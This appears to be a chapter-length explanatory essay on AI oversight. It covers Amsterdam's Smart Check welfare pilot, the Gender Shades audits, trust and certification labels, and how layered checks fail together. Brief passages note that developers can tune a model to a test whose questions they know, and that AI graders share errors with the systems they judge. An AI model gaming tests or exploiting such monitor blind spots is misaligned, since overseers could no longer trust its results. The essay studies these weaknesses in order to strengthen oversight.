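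The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would appear in about 15% of such pilots even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

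Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have struggled to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

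The evidence therefore came from the team's own live test, and the politician at the head of the organisation acted on it because he had to answer to an elected council. No regulator, court or certifier took part. The professional reviewers had approved the project. The Participation Council and Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had opposed it on principle but could not prevent the pilot. Members of the elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

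Smart Check used an interpretable model, which helped outsiders study it. Reporters could invent an applicant and see how the model would score her. But her score would not have shown that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. To find that, someone had to count the results for whole groups, as with the Dutch student-grant profile.

The city deserves credit for testing the model properly and accepting the result after spending about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. But it then went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Abandoning the algorithm does not help a woman whom a caseworker wrongly sends for investigation. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias.

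### How outsiders enforce standards

Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for its code and documents in January 2023, before the pilot, and got them immediately. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how reporters instead wrote the tests, officials ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. This resembles the proposal to let company auditors test a model through an interface. The reporters had to trust the officials to some extent, since they could have altered the totals, though the reporters saw no sign of that. In practice, the city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

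Amsterdam was unusually open. In earlier investigations, Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material. Rotterdam told Lighthouse's reporters that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. When agencies don't run these tests, journalists may be the first to check the models for bias.

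Campaigners can go to court where the law gives them grounds. In 2020, the human rights group NJCM and others won a case in The Hague against the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. The court held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025). The campaigners did not have to prove that SyRI discriminated against any particular person, which makes such a case easier to bring than one that depends on statistics the government holds.

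Outsiders can use public registers to see which systems exist. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) used the Dutch national register to check whether the country's ten largest cities were complying with data protection law. Smart Check has an entry in the same register. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page lists the data the model used, the impact assessments the city carried out, and the steps at which staff reviewed a case.

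The entry marks Smart Check as no longer in use but does not include the pilot's results. It was last edited in September 2025, yet it still lists the advantages the city had expected, including more equal treatment and better judgement than a staff member's. Another city reading it could conclude that the model had worked.

Few members of the public are likely to look at such entries. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), conducted in the American county that includes Pittsburgh, found that only 8% of respondents said they were aware of the use of public algorithms, though 73% were concerned about how little the government reveals about how they work. A register probably helps the public mainly through the reporters and campaigners who use it to decide what to investigate.

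Incident databases record AI failures and can reveal patterns across companies and countries. The AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, both depend on news coverage.

### The Gender Shades audits

The best-known example of outside pressure on AI companies began with a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. *Gender Shades* tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The companies' error rates were at most 1% for lighter-skinned men and ranged from 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women.

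Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies that the first audit named had all improved greatly, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, made about as many errors as the first three had originally. This suggests that public criticism had an effect, but does not prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs earlier. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect, so their software may have improved less on other pictures.

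It helped the auditors that anyone could send photographs to the software without permission. It also helped that the result was a number that newspapers could print and the companies could reduce by improving their products. An outsider who doubts a bank's refusal letters has a harder task, because the bank will not score thousands of invented applicants on request.

Better accuracy did not settle whether the police should use facial recognition. In June 2020, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police without a federal law. The audits had helped build the case against such sales, but the companies acted during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd.

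### Whether the public needs explanations

In all these cases, a few determined people did the checking and everyone else relied on them. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that public trust in AI has to work this way. In their view, ordinary people cannot examine a system, judge whether it is competent and honest, or decide on that basis whether to accept the risk of using it, although many researchers assume they do. People lack the expertise, often do not know that AI is involved, and usually cannot opt out. Even an expert could not examine every system that affects her life.

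In other areas, people manage this problem by trusting institutions. A hospital patient does not check a surgeon's training because she assumes that someone else has done so and can punish fraud. Knowles and Richards think the public can trust AI in a similar way if there is agreement on what the evidence about a system means, authorities visibly enforce norms, and people have the power to enforce them. They argue that widespread distrust is a reasonable response to the lack of these conditions, and that teaching people how AI works will not resolve it.

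A model card or an ethics board can help a company follow its own values, but the company is still judging itself. Knowles and Richards therefore value documentation mainly as material for outside auditors. They want auditors' decisions to build up into something like case law, so that one regulator's finding about an untrustworthy system can guide later decisions.

Experts must be able to explain a system before anyone relies on it, but Knowles and Richards argue that explanations have "no direct role in promoting public trust in AI". They even expect public explanations of a model's inner workings to damage trust, because such explanations imply that individuals have to do the regulator's job.

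The best reply is that only the affected person knows some of the relevant facts. An auditor who tests 1,000 refusal letters can discover that they leave out important factors, but not that one applicant closed several accounts that still appear in her file. The applicant can spot that error, but only if the bank tells her which data it used and how they affected the result.

Enforcement also depends on people who complain. Rejected job candidates in New York saw too little to know whether they had grounds to complain, which weakened the city's enforcement. Knowles and Richards accept that the public must be able to challenge AI, and see lawsuits as an important way to develop norms. But a person needs facts to bring a lawsuit, and CK, the woman refused a phone contract in Vienna, had to go to court just to get them. Explanations matter most when the institutions fail. New York City's department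 overlooked most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found, so anyone who relied on it alone would have been wrong to trust it.

Both sides can be right because they have different explanations in mind. The refused applicant needs to know what values the bank recorded and how they affected the decision, so that she can contest a mistake. She does not need to understand the model's inner workings to trust the bank, and she would learn little from them. Even if the bank gives her the facts she needs, regulators still have a duty to check the model.

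### What experiments and surveys have found

Knowles and Richards's prediction that explanations erode trust has found little support, though researchers have mostly tested explanations of particular decisions rather than technical accounts of a model. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on systems that give members of the public advice from the police. Every kind of explanation increased trust and trust-related behaviour. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen used a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud as test cases in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. According to FORRT's replication page for that paper, a 2025 repeat confirmed that explainability increases trust. The repeat also found a benefit from making the algorithm accessible to outsiders, which the original had not.

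However, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, regardless of what the explanation says. An earlier abstract on the second experiment, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), reports only a "limited but real" effect from telling people what else they could do. If content matters so little, a letter that omits the applicant's closed accounts may produce nearly as much trust as one that would help her find the mistake.

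General reassurance does less to build trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment in which information about a government's ethical use of AI had little effect on trust. People's existing views of privacy, government and AI mattered more. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* found that readers trusted news stories less when they learned journalists had used AI, and that detailed explanations of how and why did little to reassure them.

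Certification labels come closer to what Knowles and Richards have in mind, because they show people that an expert has checked the system. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. For high-stakes uses such as loans, hiring and medical diagnosis, average trust rose from 49 to 58 on a 100-point scale when participants learned that the AI had a label. For uses such as route planning, it rose from 67 to 73. The same people gave both ratings, and no comparison group rated the AI twice without a label, so some participants may have raised their scores because they thought they were expected to.

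Other studies suggest that a label's effect on trust depends on who issues it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also considered the credibility of the labelling authority important. These findings fit the argument that people place their trust in an institution, but they also mean that a label cannot create trust in an institution that people doubt.

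A voluntary label may affect products that lack one. Three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes* found that labels increased trust in certified systems and reduced it in uncertified ones. A small company with a good product could lose customers because it had not paid for an assessment.

Evidence about regulation comes mostly from opinion polls. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* presents British polling that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, published in December 2025. In that polling, 89% of respondents considered independent regulation of AI important, 85% wanted the government or regulators to be able to remove harmful tools from public use, and 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. Trusting News cites a 2025 Edelman survey in which only 32% of people in the United States said they trusted AI.

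These answers support Knowles and Richards's view that people want someone with power to oversee AI, but they do not prove that such oversight would make people trust AI more. An experiment could test this by describing the same system to all participants but telling only some of them that a regulator had recently fined or banned a similar one. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, come fairly close to this test, but they varied the characteristics of companies, such as their standards and guidelines, rather than how firmly the state enforces the law.

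### Higher trust and better-placed trust

Almost all of these studies measure whether trust goes up. That may satisfy an organisation that wants customers, but the public benefits only if people trust good systems more than bad ones. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust from trustworthiness and from trusting behaviour, which means acting on that trust. Gulati (2026), in *Earned, Not Manufactured*, points out that a chatbot's humanlike manner can produce trust whether or not the chatbot meets any standard.

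Labels can also affect how much people trust AI products. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some carried a traffic-light label that supposedly showed how well the product met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. People trusted products with a green light most and would pay more for them. They rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light, so a maker with poor results would have done better to show no label.

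Pfeuffer isolated the effect of the label by assigning the labels at random to products that did not exist. The experiment shows that people understand such a label and act on it, even when nobody has checked anything. A few interviewees in the Swiss study saw this danger and warned that labels without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

How much a label should raise trust depends on how often the certifier makes mistakes. Suppose 50 of 100 systems deserve trust, and two certifiers each approve 45 of those 50. The lenient certifier also approves 30 of the other 50, while the strict one approves only five.

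| Certifier | Good systems approved | Bad systems approved | Approved systems that deserve trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| Strict | 45 | 5 | 90% |

A customer who picked a system at random would be right half the time. The lenient label improves those odds only slightly, but it looks the same as the strict one. If both labels raise her trust by nine points, at least one raises it by the wrong amount.

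Experience might eventually correct misplaced trust in a certified AI system. A summary by the vendor OwnYourAI describes research in which people lost more trust in an unreliable AI system if it had a certificate, because they had expected more of it. But people can only adjust their trust this way if they can see the failures. Someone who uses a voice assistant will notice its mistakes, but a borrower who is refused a loan may never learn that the bank's certified model made one.

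If certifiers and regulators published their refusals as well as their approvals, the public could judge them better. Knowles and Richards similarly recommend that authorities and companies openly acknowledge when they find a harmful system and withdraw it. Amsterdam has done the difficult part by stopping Smart Check and letting reporters examine it. The city could now add the pilot's results to the model's entry in the register.

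## How several layers of oversight can fail together

Even a strict certifier approves some bad systems, so the usual advice is to add more checks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that others still work when one fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection each one adds. A short calculation shows how much that protection depends on the layers being independent.

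### The arithmetic of three checks

Suppose a bank's validator, an outside auditor and a regulator each examine every faulty credit model, and each misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, the auditor misses 20% of the models that got past the validator, and the regulator misses 20% of the rest. The share that gets past all three is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%.

Now suppose a quarter of each check's misses come from a single cause that defeats all three, such as a misleading document on which they all rely. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a standard way to handle this, the beta factor model. It splits failures into a shared fraction $\beta$ and an independent remainder. With a miss rate $m$ of 0.2 and $\beta$ of 0.25, the shared cause hides 5% of faulty models from everyone, and each check misses another 15% for reasons of its own:

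$$P(\text{all three miss}) \approx \beta m + \bigl((1-\beta)m\bigr)^3 = 0.05 + 0.15^3 \approx 0.053$$

About 5% of faulty models now get through, nearly seven times as many as before.

| Share of misses with a common cause | All three checks miss | All four miss, if the bank adds another |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

When the shared fraction is 25%, a fourth check barely helps because it cannot catch the models that the common cause hides. Halving the shared fraction would help much more, cutting joint misses to about 3%.

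Both calculations assume that a single finding is enough to stop a faulty model. If managers can overrule the validator, more faulty models get through. The second calculation also assumes that the common cause always defeats all three checks, so it exaggerates the problem if one of the checks sometimes still works.

The 25% is only an illustration. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen give figures for the fraction of failures that are shared: 0.5% to 10% from an industrial safety standard, and 30% as the worst case on another checklist. Those figures are for equipment such as sensors. Institutions that all read the same report could easily share a larger fraction of their failures.

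In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether methods for making AI systems safe would fail together. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven ways they could fail and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of them.

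Checks can also fail together without a common mistake, because some faults are hard for any check to find. Suppose half of all faulty models have an obvious fault, which each of three checks misses 5% of the time, and half have a subtle one, which each misses 35% of the time. Each check misses 20% of faulty models overall, but all three miss about 2% of them, rather than the 0.8% expected if their misses were independent.

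Software experiments have found this kind of overlap. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million test inputs, and two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the shared specification.

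Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let programs vote in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Overlapping checks are therefore worth having, but multiplying their miss rates is not a reliable way to estimate their value.

### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known model of layered safety, by the British psychologist James Reason, compares each layer of protection to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are the layer's weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US health agency AHRQ, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Staff label the side on scans, sign the correct site when the surgeon first meets the patient, and check the mark again in the operating room. The mistake reaches the patient only if all of these precautions fail.

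*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the idea to a pub in 1987, where Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes with holes on a napkin. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official, later suggested depicting the planes as slices of cheese. Reason wanted investigators to look beyond the person who made the last mistake to what he called latent conditions, such as poor training, which managers may create long before an accident.

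Leveson, who co-led the programming experiment, objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes the barriers are independent and treats the alignment of their holes as partly random. Sidney Dekker argues that the model encourages people to repair parts one at a time and neglect the whole. Kroll and colleagues add that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

The bank's refusal letters could fail in this way. The validator confirms that the SHAP values are exact, the loan officer confirms that the applicant missed a payment, and the auditor confirms that the applicant's letter gives the factor with the largest attribution. All three are correct and have done their assigned jobs, but the applicant still doesn't learn that the bank counted accounts she had closed.

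Reason replied that he had never intended the model as a scientific theory that an experiment could refute. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as a picture that people from different professions can share and that includes senior managers as well as front-line staff. They point out that critics mostly attack the simplified version from 2000. In a 1993 version, Reason drew a separate path from managers' decisions to the barriers. A single budget cut could therefore open holes in several barriers at once, which is the kind of shared cause that Leveson says the model ignores.

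Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, mostly in health-care quality and policy, who said they knew the model well. When asked how to make care safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice. Perneger counts both answers as correct, but plugging a hole works better than adding a slice if the hole runs through every slice.

### What AI overseers have in common

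Overseers who read the same documents can all miss the same omission. Suppose the bank's technical file describes its SHAP settings accurately but does not mention that the letters leave out decisive factors. The validator, a certifier and a supervisor could each read the file carefully and approve it. Brundage and colleagues warn that at the lower levels of assurance, the only ones feasible for frontier AI so far, auditors depend more heavily on information from the company.

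Layers of oversight can also fail together when they share a metric. If the bank's tests, the technical standard and the outside audit all check whether a letter gives a reason that could have reversed the refusal, none of them will detect that the letter left out another reason. Amsterdam's Smart Check team corrected the model on its chosen fairness measure but never checked for bias against parents. A second auditor using that measure would have missed that bias too.

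Layers of oversight can also fail together because they all lack the same data. If a lender's model wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood, there are no repayment records to reveal the error, because those borrowers were never given loans. The developer, the validator and the auditor all lack this evidence, and so would a second auditor. To get it, the lender would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, and accept the losses.

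A company's control over money and access can weaken several checks even if nobody lies. The company may choose the auditor, decide which employees the auditor can interview, and employ the staff who prepare the evidence for the regulator. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator, which was meant to be a separate layer of oversight, had delegated so much work that Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself. According to Brundage and colleagues, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

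Overseers increasingly use AI tools, which may share weaknesses with the systems they examine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. Models used as graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted mistakes that they also made. The models tested are now old, but greater accuracy alone is unlikely to solve a problem that grew with accuracy. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an AI tool from a different company provides an independent check.

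Audits of one system at a time can also miss harm that several systems cause together. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement among models is legitimate, since competent recruiters should agree about unsuitable candidates.

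*Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that the later stages of training made models from ten families agree more, and that callback rates for older applicants fell. It recommends that regulators use standardised audits to measure how closely different firms' biases match. Otherwise, every employer could pass its own audit while all of them reject the same older applicants.

### When breaking a rule pays

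Oversight can also work by deterrence, if firms expect it to catch them. A firm that cares only about money complies when

$$d \times F > c$$

where $d$ is the probability of detection, $F$ is the penalty and $c$ is the cost of complying.

Suppose complete refusal letters cost a lender €200,000 a year to write and the penalty for incomplete ones is €2 million. The lender complies only if the yearly chance of detection is above 10%. If the authority inspects one lender in 20 each year and finds the fault in 80% of the offenders it inspects, the chance of detection is 4% and the expected penalty is €80,000. The lender saves €120,000 a year by breaking the rule. To make compliance the less expensive choice, the authority could raise the penalty above €5 million or inspect more than one lender in eight each year.

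More layers could also change the result. If three bodies each have an independent 4% chance of finding the fault, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.96^3$, or 11.5%. The expected penalty rises to about €230,000, so complying pays. But if all three inspect the same lenders with the same test, the chance stays at 4% and the lender still has no financial reason to comply. This calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, which may lead many firms to comply anyway.

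The simple condition also treats the authority's inspections as fixed. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, examine a game in which inspectors respond to incentives as well. A violator gains $g$ and pays $p$ if an inspector checks. Each inspection costs the inspector $k$, and catching a violator earns a reward $r$. In equilibrium,

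$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{k}{r} \qquad\qquad \text{inspection rate} = \frac{g}{p}$$

At these rates, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. Suppose an inspection costs €20,000 and always detects a violation if there is one, and each detection is worth €100,000 to the authority. With the lender's figures for $g$ and $p$, 20% of firms violate the rule and the authority inspects 10%. If lawmakers double the penalty, inspections fall to 5% but violations stay at 20%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and finds the same pattern in a model of one AI system auditing another. To reduce violations in this game, lawmakers have to make inspections cheaper or reward inspectors more for finding violations.

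Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulated limited populations in which people copy whatever behavior seems successful. Large penalties did suppress violations there, but they lost their general deterrent effect when inspectors were extremely rare compared with the people they inspected. That may be the more realistic case for a small AI regulator supervising thousands of companies.

Other models add the people who use AI. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), developers choose whether to comply with the rules, regulators choose whether to enforce them, and users choose whether to trust the system. Safe development and trust can emerge if regulators have an incentive to do their job well. They can also emerge if users trust AI only when regulators are effective, provided that regulation does not cost too much. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can act as watchdogs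 over developers or regulators. Users would need information from such commentators because few can judge a regulator's performance themselves.

In *Trust or Check?* (2026), trust means monitoring a system less often, and some incentives let companies shift growing risks onto users who monitor less. The refused applicant is in a weaker position than the users in the paper's models. The bank uses the AI system, so she cannot punish a bad developer by choosing another product.

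A weak rule can make an AI system less safe than no rule would, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In its model, one company develops a general AI system and a specialist adapts it. Without regulation, the specialist always adds some safety work to the developer's. A low legal minimum can lead the developer to do less, because the specialist will make up the difference, but only as far as the minimum. This result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often weak rules backfire.

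### What extra layers cost

Reviewers may check less carefully when they know others are checking too. If three reviewers each miss 20% of faults when working alone but 40% when they expect someone else to catch what they miss, the three together miss 6.4%. Two careful reviewers would miss only 4%. Kroll and colleagues describe the related "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody can say who was responsible for its failure. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that organisations routinely deploy language models without naming anyone accountable for them.

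Extra checks also stop more good systems. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of good systems, and do so independently, about 14% will draw at least one objection. Investigating those objections takes time, and managers who see many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Preparing a separate report for each reviewer also means reformatting test results, which leaves engineers less time for testing.

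Much of this cost is fixed, so it burdens small firms most. A $300,000 audit would take 10% of annual revenue at a company with $3 million in revenue, but only 0.01% at one with $3 billion. Lighter duties for small firms reduce the burden, but a small firm's hiring tool can still reject thousands of people. Duties based on the number of people affected and the possible harm would fit the risk better than duties based on revenue alone.

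Disclosure can help people game a system. If the bank published its exact threshold for open accounts, a risky borrower could close a few for a month and reopen them after getting the loan. Developers can similarly tune a model to a test if they know the questions. Authorities can reduce this risk by publishing the standard but keeping the test cases secret. The risk of gaming is still a poor reason to refuse the applicant an explanation of her own result, because she needs that explanation to correct the bank's records.

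### Which remedies have worked elsewhere

Food safety uses several layers of testing rather than a single source of evidence. Brundage and colleagues describe how farmers test raw milk, factories test it again on arrival, and government inspectors take random samples along the supply chain. These groups use different methods and have different incentives, so one is likely to catch contamination that another misses. The system can still fail badly. In 2008, a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, and thousands of babies went to hospital.

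A credit regulator could apply the same principle by drawing its own sample of refusals from the bank's decision log and submitting invented applications, without relying on the bank's technical file. A consumer group could collect letters directly from refused applicants. The regulator and the consumer group would then be unlikely to miss a fault for the same reason.

The evidence on protecting people who report problems is mixed. After the 737 MAX crashes, a 2020 US law limited manufacturers' self-certification and strengthened whistleblower protection, but passing the law does not prove that staff now speak freely. Repeated warnings from engineers did not stop the Challenger launch. Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect if the dissent was insincere. Training teams to overcome hierarchy has a better record, but Kroll and colleagues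 point out that a junior pilot's objection matters only if the organisation will accept the consequences of acting on it.

Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed how vulnerable the bank's bonds were to rising interest rates, but nobody had to act on the result. Afterwards, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. To avoid a similar failure, an AI developer or lender could name one person who must either fix a reported fault or stop the system, and agree beforehand which findings require one or the other.

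The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began in the 1960s, makes safety work on submarine hulls hard to skip. Since then, the Navy has lost one submarine at sea, the *Scorpion*, after cutting safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. This record is encouraging evidence for checks that a deadline cannot override, but submarines sink too rarely for it to prove how much the programme contributed.

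Auditors need checking too. Brundage and colleagues propose a body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The Gujarat pollution experiment offers stronger evidence for part of this idea, because the scheme that made auditors more truthful included repeat measurements.

Such a body could also measure how often the layers miss the same faults. It could give the same 100 models, each with a planted fault, to validators, auditors and regulators separately, and record which faults each group missed. If each group missed 20 and the misses were independent, about one model would get past all three. If five did, the groups would probably share a weakness, and those five models would be the best place to look for it.
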